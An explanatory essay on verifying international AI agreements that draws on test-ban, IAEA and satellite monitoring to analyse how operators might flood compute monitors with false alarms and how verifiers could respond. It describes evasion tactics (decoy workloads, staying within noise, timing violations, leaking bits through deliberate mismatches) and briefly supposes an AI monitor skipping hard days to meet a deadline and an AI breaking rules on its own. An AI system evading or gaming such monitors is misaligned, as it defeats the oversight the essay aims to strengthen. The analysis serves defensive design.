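On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Tohoku, Japan. According to CTBTO's *One year after Fukushima*, the network detected 800 aftershocks that day and about 10,000 in the following months. The bulletin for 2010 listed 38,089 events, or about 104 a day, so the first day's aftershocks alone were nearly eight times the 2010 daily average. The total for 2011 was 44,761, only 18% more than in 2010, so a manager who planned staffing from annual totals would not have anticipated the surge.

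In CTBTO's *Session on the 11 March 2011 Japanese Event and Its Aftermath* (2022), Spiro Spiliopoulos and analysts at the International Data Centre reported that their workload rose to many times the average after the earthquake and took some months to fall back. Analysing the whole aftershock sequence also took months. The centre's target was to publish each day's bulletin within ten days. The draft manual would require publication within 48 hours on 98% of days once the treaty is in force, which allows about seven late bulletins a year.

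Spiliopoulos pointed out that the easiest way to meet this target after a large earthquake would be to skip entire days early in the sequence. Suppose analysts can review 150 events a day, a normal day brings 100, and one day brings 900. If they work through the days in order, the backlog makes 12 daily bulletins late. If they put off the busy day, only that day's bulletin is late. Putting it off meets the target but leaves the day when an explosion would be hardest to notice unreviewed. Spiliopoulos suggested that the target might need to change. A deadline for an AI monitor could create the same incentive, and an operator who knew this could time a violation for the busiest day.

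The centre did not operate around the clock, and staff put in extra work to cope. In its annual report for 2011, CTBTO (2012) concluded that it needed special arrangements for temporary surges and better software for aftershocks.

One promising method is waveform cross-correlation. Aftershocks come from nearly the same place, so their waves reach a station along nearly the same path and look alike. Software can use the recording of one confirmed aftershock as a template to search for similar signals. *Efforts toward automatic aftershock sequences processing at the International Data Centre* describes a project to compare how three aftershock-processing programs handle the Tohoku sequence and three later ones. It warns that aftershocks can delay the bulletin and mask a secret test.

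Templates may also reveal how many events the analysts have missed. According to *Comprehensive recovery of a weak aftershock sequence in the North Atlantic* (2017), the reviewed bulletin lacked 50% to 70% of the valid events in two earlier aftershock sequences. *International Data Centre* (2012) estimated that about 600 events were missing from a sequence near Sumatra, but extrapolated this from one template out of 16. These estimates come from the method's developers, and the missing events were mostly weak. If the estimates are right, the software could shorten the work on known aftershocks but also give analysts many new ones to check. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021), which searched for weak aftershocks of two North Korean nuclear tests, did not ask analysts to confirm the aftershocks it found because many were close to or below the background noise.

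A government could prepare a nuclear test and wait for an earthquake to delay the analysts. The seismic evidence would survive the delay because the centre keeps its recordings, but any radioactive gases from the test would decay in the meantime.

### Radioactive samples after Fukushima

The earthquake also led to the accident at the Fukushima nuclear power plant, which flooded a different part of the network, the radionuclide stations, with detections. These stations collect particles and gases from the air to look for traces of a nuclear explosion. More than 1,600 of their particle samples contained material from Fukushima. Over 400 reached the highest alert level, which means they contained unusual amounts of several man-made radioactive substances, at least one of them from nuclear fission. Such samples may normally go to a specialist laboratory, but CTBTO sent only some of them to avoid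 overwhelming the laboratories.

Ranking the samples by alert level did not help, because hundreds with the same innocent cause were at the top. But analysts had an independent explanation, because the accident was public knowledge and weather models predicted when the radioactive cloud would reach each station.

The French national data centre found that high radioactivity at Takasaki, about 200 kilometres from the plant, also affected the xenon detectors. They couldn't register new signals while processing earlier ones, and traces of earlier samples affected later measurements, so the French analysts had to use special procedures to interpret the data.

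### Xenon from medical-isotope plants

Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but not that the explosion was nuclear. Radioactive xenon can provide that evidence, because it may seep through rock after an underground test and drift thousands of kilometres. Plants that make medical isotopes by splitting uranium atoms also release xenon, which can resemble the xenon from a bomb. In 2011 the CTBTO called these plants the biggest source of background xenon and expected new ones to cause more irrelevant detections.

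One way to tell the two sources apart is to compare different forms of xenon, especially xenon-135. But half of any amount of xenon-135 decays in about nine hours, and less than half a percent is left after three days, so there is often too little for this comparison by the time the gas reaches a station. This rapid decay probably helps to explain why the CTBTO described the network's coverage of xenon-135 as poor.

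Scientists set out to measure background xenon, with funding from the European Union, because raising the alarm threshold would have hidden weak traces of real tests. They first took short measurements in Belgium, Germany, Kuwait, South Africa and Thailand, finishing in July 2009. These greatly improved the map of background xenon and the understanding of isotope plants. Because a few weeks may not be typical, a second project used mobile equipment to measure for at least six months. The centre also calculates every day where the air at each station came from, so analysts can check whether it passed a known isotope plant. At the end of 2011, the centre had xenon detectors at 29 stations and still could not explain the background in every case.

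Xenon detected downwind of a known plant could plausibly have come from the plant, but that isn't proof, and a country could blame its plant for xenon from a nuclear test. Analysts can check the seismic data for an explosion at the right time and place, since the plant could not explain one. Records of when the plant released xenon and how much would be another check, if someone other than the operator verified them.

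### False alarms in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert uranium or plutonium to make them. As Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains, countries declare their nuclear material and inspectors regularly verify the accounts. At a plant that processes plutonium, the calculation is:

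missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero even if nobody has taken anything, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA usually accepts a false-alarm probability of up to 5% when it plans inspections. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this means raising an alarm when the apparent loss exceeds 1.645 standard deviations. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. The chance of noticing such a loss depends on how precise the measurements are:

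| Standard deviation of the balance | Alarm threshold | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 3.3 kg | 99% |
| 5 kg | 8.2 kg | 48% |
| 10 kg | 16.4 kg | 20% |

An operator could exploit this by measuring carelessly, because larger errors raise the threshold without causing extra alarms. This is much like the effect of the training windows that Kimpson slipped into the recordings used to set his detector's threshold. The IAEA therefore publishes target values for measurement errors, and its inspectors take their own measurements.

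A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable because there are few balances to check. Checking a hundred produces about five false alarms. At the same rate, the hypothetical network of 1,000 AI facilities would produce 14,400 false alarms a day.

An alarm in material accounting starts an inquiry. Inspectors can recheck the records, measure the material again, ask the operator for an explanation and examine seals and camera images. If they can't resolve the matter, the agency's director general can take it to the Board of Governors, where member states decide whether the country has broken its obligations. Inspectors have time for this because they can remeasure plutonium that is still in the plant. They could check a finished training run only if the facility had kept reliable records.

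Surveillance cameras create a problem more like that of an AI monitor, because they produce long series of images in which nothing important happens. Software can compare successive images and show inspectors only those in which something changed. This removes empty scenes but still flags a worker walking past. Programs that learn to recognise objects such as transport casks could reduce these false alarms. Inspectors could correct the programs' errors most easily if the agency kept all the original images, so that they could go back to those the software had skipped.

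A monitoring system with few false alarms can also miss violations if it looks in the wrong place. According to Baker, the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. The strengthened version has had no known major failure.

### Sorting satellite images

Under some of their arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's weapons mainly by satellite. Later treaties added declarations and inspections. Matt Korda and Igor Morić have proposed a modern version for nuclear arms, in which machine learning would select satellite images for people to review.

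Missile silos suit satellite monitoring because they are large and stay in one place. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) contrasts them with biological laboratories, where the same tank may produce beer, vaccines or weapons. But software that looks for changes at a silo will also flag shadows, snow and building work. A country could trigger false alarms on purpose by parking trucks around its silos or putting up unnecessary covers. The early American-Soviet treaties dealt with part of this problem by banning deliberate concealment that impeded verification. An AI agreement could similarly ban decoy workloads, though the verifier would still have to prove that a workload was a decoy.

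### What carries over to AI computing

Faking an event that the test-ban network will detect is expensive. In January 2011 the CTBTO coordinated an explosion of 100 tonnes of conventional explosives in the Negev desert, and three of the network's infrasound stations picked it up, one of them 6,400 kilometres away. A data centre's power use is also a physical signal, and is hard to forge if the verifier controls the meter, but an operator who can run a decoy workload doesn't need to forge it.

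The explosion was also a positive control. Stations to the east detected it because of the winter winds. In a similar test in August 2009, the winds had made detection easier for stations to the west. An AI verifier should repeat its controls under different workloads and in different seasons, because cooling needs change a facility's power use.

Isotope plants are few enough to map, and the largest data centres may be too. A map of the plants stays useful for years because each plant keeps making the same products. A data centre can change its work within minutes, so a record of its normal activity could soon be out of date. The operator could also influence that record while the verifier was compiling it.

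The treaty organisation supplies data and leaves the final assessment to governments, which can examine the original recordings themselves. Its analysts can therefore list a doubtful event without accusing anybody. An AI agreement could divide the work in the same way, and Daley proposes a jointly run technical secretariat that would compare records of chip use with other evidence. But detailed data from AI chips could reveal commercial or military secrets. If the secretariat could not share the data, governments would have to rely on its judgement more than they rely on that of the analysts in Vienna.

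Follow-up inspections have the same drawback, because each one gives the other side a chance to spy. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The inspections were needed because seismologists couldn't always tell an explosion from an earthquake. He argues that engineers can measure how often a monitor raises false alarms, but governments decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. An annual quota also limits how many alerts anyone can investigate on site, so with three inspections a year, an operator might need only three convincing decoys to use them all.

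## Telling a deliberate flood from faults and harmless activity

An operator who deliberately floods a monitor with false alarms can blame a faulty sensor or say the work was harmless, and an honest operator with the same alarms would say the same. Cankaya (2026) calls this the attribution problem in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper proposes a way to check AI work under an agreement between rival states. Nobody has built the system, and Cankaya published the draft to invite corrections.

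### Checking AI work by rerunning it

Power-based detectors infer from outside what the chips are doing. Cankaya's system would rerun a random sample of the work:

1. Network taps sit on the cables that connect a group of servers to the outside. They turn the passing data into hashes, short codes that almost certainly change if the data change, and send only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The operator keeps the data, along with a list of what each stretch of it was, such as the answer to a customer's prompt.
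3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to load the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside the data centre.
4. These computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the declared work and compare the result with the recorded output. They also look for breaches of the agreement, such as training or the use of an unapproved model.
5. The group contains at least three independent systems: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. They must agree before any result leaves the building.

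A check can fail in three ways.

| What goes wrong | Possible causes | What follows in Cankaya's design |
|---|---|---|
| The data are missing or don't match the hash | Lost or altered records | The operator has failed the check |
| The rerun gives a different output | A false declaration, different work or a technical problem | An investigation |
| The computers disagree | A fault or tampering in one of them | No result leaves, and an investigation begins |

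Counting missing data as a failure avoids having to work out why it is missing, because the operator is responsible for the records either way. This seems fair, since an honest operator can keep backups. A failed rerun or a disagreement between the computers still needs an explanation.

### Deterring a cheat who wants to stay hidden

Cankaya thinks that random checks can be enough because a government that stays in the agreement will want to hide any cheating. He takes this idea from cryptography. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, studied computations by parties who don't trust each other. Their "covert adversary" may cheat but doesn't want the others to catch him. Cankaya's condition for deterring him is:

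chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating

Even a low chance of detection can deter an attacker if the penalty is high, as with random checks of alerts. Unlike an openly hostile attacker, who can keep trying until something works, a covert attacker fails if a single attempt is discovered.

The checks can also be sparse. In one of Cankaya's examples, 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day, and the verifier checks about 11,000 of them, or one in 1.6 million. If every check succeeds, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. Nearly five million requests a day could still be breaking them, and Cankaya asks readers how much hidden work would matter.

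Both arguments rest on the assumption that a failed check means cheating, which is much safer in cryptography than under a treaty. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) defines a kind of security in which the protocol must almost never label a party a cheat just for stopping early, and a dishonest party must not be able to frame an honest one. An honest party who catches a cheat under such a scheme can produce a certificate that proves it to everyone (*Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing*, 2023), but a power meter can't provide such proof.

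Cankaya writes that a mismatch may come from cheating, from a cosmic ray that flips a bit, or from software that misjudges an unusual case. If cheats can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, deterrence weakens. Suppose the loss from getting caught is 50 times the gain from cheating, and the verifier detects 10% of cheating. The expected loss is then five times the gain. If the verifier dismisses nine out of ten detected cases as malfunctions, the expected loss drops to half the gain, and cheating becomes worthwhile.

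Treating every malfunction as a violation would be no better. Cankaya expects that false alarms would then quickly destroy the agreement. He therefore wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms and their causes before they use it. He also wants them to agree on a procedure of increasing disclosure and investigation that reliably ends in a finding of technical error or malice. He doesn't specify the procedure, and asks for ideas from people who have worked on verifying nuclear, chemical and biological agreements.

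### The objection about false alarms

Some of the checks require judgement. It is easy to check whether a model is on an approved list, but harder to tell whether somebody used it for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. Cankaya suggests that "inspector agents", AI programs that read the sampled records, could make these judgements.

In the online discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a reader called Fowler expected these agents to raise so many false alarms that a cheating operator could persuade the verifier to disregard them. Another reader added that the deterrence argument works only if a flag means cheating. Otherwise, an operator could cheat without evading the checks, by staying within the normal level of noise while the verifier got used to dismissing anomalies as false alarms. The reader also rejected Cankaya's view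 that what to do about a flag is partly a political question and so outside the paper's scope, because the detector's false-alarm rate limits what any investigation can conclude, whoever runs it.

Another critic in the same discussion raised a related objection, that reruns would rarely match exactly. Cankaya replied that AI software normally gives identical results under fixed conditions, at least for inference, and that he had tested this on different hardware. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the state left by earlier ones. In answer to another question, Cankaya suggested starting with inference and auditing finished models until there is a good way to verify training. The critic thought flags would be most ambiguous in such audits.

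By mid-August 2026, Cankaya had not replied to the point about false alarms. His answer on reruns addresses part of it, because exact reruns should produce few accidental mismatches. It doesn't address inspector agents, and his paper lists a low false-alarm rate for them as an open research problem. Nobody has measured how often these agents would flag honest work in such a system, so any test of the objection has to use invented figures.

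### How much noise it takes to hide a cheat

Take a new invented network of 1,000 facilities, of which ten (1%) cheat. The monitor flags 90% of cheating facilities.

| Honest facilities flagged | Flagged facilities that cheat | Flagged facilities that are honest | Chance that a flagged facility is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| 50% | 9 | 495 | 1.8% |

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a flag raises the chance of cheating from 1% to 15%, which is a good reason to look more closely but not enough for an accusation. If decoys, faults or an unreliable inspector agent raise the false-alarm rate to 50%, the chance after a flag is less than 2%, so the flag is very weak evidence of cheating.

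A flood of false alarms could make a reasonable-sounding rule fail. Baker and colleagues give the example of a verifier who is satisfied with 90% confidence that an operator is complying. At the lower noise level, a flagged facility has an 85% chance of complying, so this verifier would investigate it. During the flood, that chance rises to 98%, so the verifier would leave the facility alone, even though the monitor still flags nine of the ten cheating facilities.

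The verifier could penalise every flagged facility, but 98% of those penalised would be innocent. The policy would still deter some cheating, but less than before, because honest operators would also face a high risk of a penalty. At the lower noise level, cheating raises an operator's chance of a penalty by 85 percentage points, from 5% to 90%. During the flood, cheating adds only 40 points, so the penalty would have to be at least 2.5 times the gain from cheating to deter it, up from 1.2 times.

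The objection therefore holds for a verifier who relies on one noisy check. A second check helps if it measures something the flood doesn't affect. Suppose it also flags 90% of cheats and 5% of honest facilities, and its errors are independent of the first check's. Applying it to the 504 facilities flagged during the flood leaves about eight cheats and 25 honest facilities, so the chance that a facility flagged by both checks is cheating rises to 25%. A third check of the same quality, also independent, raises it to 85%. The verifier has to carry out 504 second checks instead of 59, but the flood hasn't hidden the cheats. If the flood also sets off the second check at half of the honest facilities, the chance of cheating after that check is only 3%.

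Staying within the noise also limits how much an operator can hide. Baker and colleagues note that methods based on random samples may struggle to tell small violations from statistical noise. The limit depends on how often honest reruns fail. If honest operators fail 5% of reruns and the verifier tolerates that, an operator whose own equipment never fails could falsely declare 5% of his work. In Cankaya's example of 17 billion daily requests, that would be 850 million. If honest reruns fail only once in 100,000 times, he could hide about 170,000 a day.

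A verifier can compensate for some accidental failures by running more checks. If there are no accidental failures, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching an operator who declares 1% of his work falsely. If 5% of checks fail by accident, the same 300 checks produce about 15 failures without any cheating, and the false declarations add only three. The verifier would need roughly 6,200 checks to reliably distinguish cheating from accidental failures alone. This works only if the verifier knows the accidental failure rate and the rate stays the same, and an operator who can cause failures on purpose will try to prevent that.

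### Whether a treaty monitor is harder to flood than a network

Someone who floods a company's network can hide the source by sending traffic from fake addresses or other people's computers, but alerts under an AI agreement come from a particular sensor in a particular building, and the verifier knows who runs it. This applies only to facilities the verifier knows about. A reader of Cankaya's draft pointed out that a government could build secret data centres, and Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem that his system doesn't solve.

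According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), physical inspections to locate AI chips could start immediately if inspectors had access to the data centres. Decoy workloads also occupy real chips, whereas forging a packet takes almost no resources.

A flood of alerts is itself useful information for the verifier, as Snort's maintainers said of alert storms on networks. To use invented figures, suppose an honest operator has an unexplained rise in alerts in 2% of months and a cheating one in 40%. If 1% of operators cheat, a rise increases the chance that an operator is cheating from 1% to about 17%. The inference is weak if many honest facilities have just installed the same software update. A rise at several of a government's sites may also show that the government is cheating without showing where.

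A flood of false alarms doesn't destroy the evidence if the operator must keep records. In Cankaya's design, the verifier can go back to old hashes and ask for the matching data months later, when better software may be available, so an operator would have to anticipate what that software could find. But Cankaya adds that penalties must come in time to deter anyone, so a flood that delays the verifier until a secret model is in use may still be worthwhile.

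Other features of a treaty make flooding easier. The operator owns the premises and controls the power supply, the cooling and the timing of the work. Cankaya notes that the operator can also practise attacks in secret on a copy of the monitoring equipment. He could use the copy to find permitted work that triggers the alarm at little cost, and try it on the real system only when he knows it works.

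An operator who causes false alarms on purpose can blame a malfunction. A company can block a suspicious address without proving anything, but a government that accuses another of cheating needs evidence that will persuade its allies, and a mistake could do lasting damage. The operator may also be able to plausibly accuse the verifier of causing the faults to spy on him. The verifier's own computer could reveal one bit of secret information each time it deliberately reported a wrong result, because the other computers would disagree and no result would leave the building.

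A deliberate flood of false alarms seems harder to hide under a treaty than on a network, but easier to explain away. How serious that is depends mainly on whether the verifier can obtain a second kind of evidence that the operator doesn't control.

The deterrence argument doesn't apply in some cases. A government that wants to discredit the monitor, or is about to leave the agreement, may not mind if others suspect it. An AI system could also break the rules on its own initiative, without the operator's knowledge. The threat of a penalty for the operator might not influence the system, and the operator's denial would be sincere.

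### From an alert to an accusation

Designers of AI verification have said little about what should happen after an ambiguous alert. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assigns dispute resolution and penalties to an agreement's institutions but covers only the technical mechanisms. Baker and colleagues give a short list of responses in order of severity, from a request for clarification to partial penalties. The sequence below combines their list with Cankaya's checks and puts steps that take little effort before intrusive ones.

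| Step | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Test the sensor | Whether the equipment is working | Whether the flagged work was permitted |
| Compare independent sensors | Whether something unusual happened at the facility | What it was, if the same work can set off every sensor |
| Ask for an explanation | A specific claim to check | Whether the claim is true |
| Replay or sample the work | Whether the sampled records match the declaration | What happened outside the records, or why |
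| Escalate | What the operator's staff, equipment and full records show | How governments should respond |

An inspector can test the sensor by running a positive control or replacing it with a spare. If the alerts stop with the spare, the old sensor was probably faulty. If they continue, something else at the facility is causing them, though it may still be a fault in the power supply. The inspector can also check similar sensors elsewhere, because a bad software update would affect all sensors of the same type at about the same time, whoever operates the building. The operator shouldn't be able to choose which sensor is tested or when.

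Comparing sensors helps separate a fault from real activity. If a power meter shows the rhythm of training and a probe on the chips' supply cables doesn't, one of them may be broken, or the operator may be hiding the activity from the probe. If both show it, a fault is unlikely because both sensors would have to fail at once, but a decoy could still be the cause.

**Asking for an explanation** is useful even though the operator may lie, because a detailed answer commits him to claims the verifier can check. He should say which jobs ran, on which chips and at what times, before he knows which records the verifier will sample. A good explanation can also be tested. If the operator blames a nightly test of a model, he can run it at noon for a few days, and the alerts should move with it. This would confirm the cause but not the motive, since he could also run a decoy at noon. The verifier could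 then ask him to change the job so that it no longer triggers the alarm. An honest operator might have a good reason to refuse, but refusing an easy change would be suspicious.

**Replaying the work** can resolve many of the alerts that decoys cause. Suppose an operator sends inference requests in waves, so that the power readings resemble those of training. If the verifier replays 300 randomly chosen requests and they all produce the recorded answers, it can conclude that nearly all of the recorded requests were real, even if it doesn't know why they came in waves.

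Computing work that sends nothing past the taps leaves no record to replay. Cankaya therefore also wants to compare how busy the chips were with how much output they produced. A decoy that discards its results would use a lot of computing time with no output to account for it. He refers to other researchers' work on this method, which they had not yet published.

Replay creates a new and easy way to cause false alarms. To reproduce a result exactly, the verifier's computers need details such as the software version, how the work was divided among the chips and how many requests the chips processed together. An operator who recorded one of these details wrongly would cause a mismatch without running a decoy. The computers could try nearby values, and a match would show that the work was genuine and the log was wrong. Many such errors would still be a reason to demand better records.

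Most of this equipment doesn't exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that verification of AI work in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Until then, a verifier would have to rely more on explanations and visits.

**Escalation** can begin with a closer look at one group of servers, for instance by adding sensors or replaying a much larger sample. Baker and colleagues also suggest pausing the chips. A pause limits the harm if the operator is cheating. It also tests the sensor, because alerts that continue while the chips are off can't come from the chips' work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes challenge inspections like those under the chemical weapons treaty, in which one member state can request a surprise inspection of another. Inspection quotas and the political backlash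 from a wrong accusation limit how often a verifier can use them.

If the investigation finds a violation, someone still has to work out who was responsible. A customer may have broken the rules on rented chips without the cloud provider knowing, or a company may have broken them without its government knowing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers to report violations on their chips and governments to report violations on their territory, since both should notice them before an international verifier does. A failure to report might then indicate complicity. During a flood of false alarms, a provider could claim that it too had lost track of which alerts mattered, so the agreement would need to set a deadline for providers to investigate alerts.

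Even a thorough investigation may find what caused the alerts but not whether the operator meant to cause them. An agreement can make the motive less important by limiting how many unexplained alerts a facility may have. Above the limit, the operator would have to change his schedule or accept more sensors, whether the cause was a fault, bad luck or sabotage. Cankaya proposes a similar limit for faults in his evaluation computers, above which they would raise suspicion. An operator could exploit such an allowance by using it up every month, so the limit has to be low enough that whatever he could hide within it would be too small to matter.
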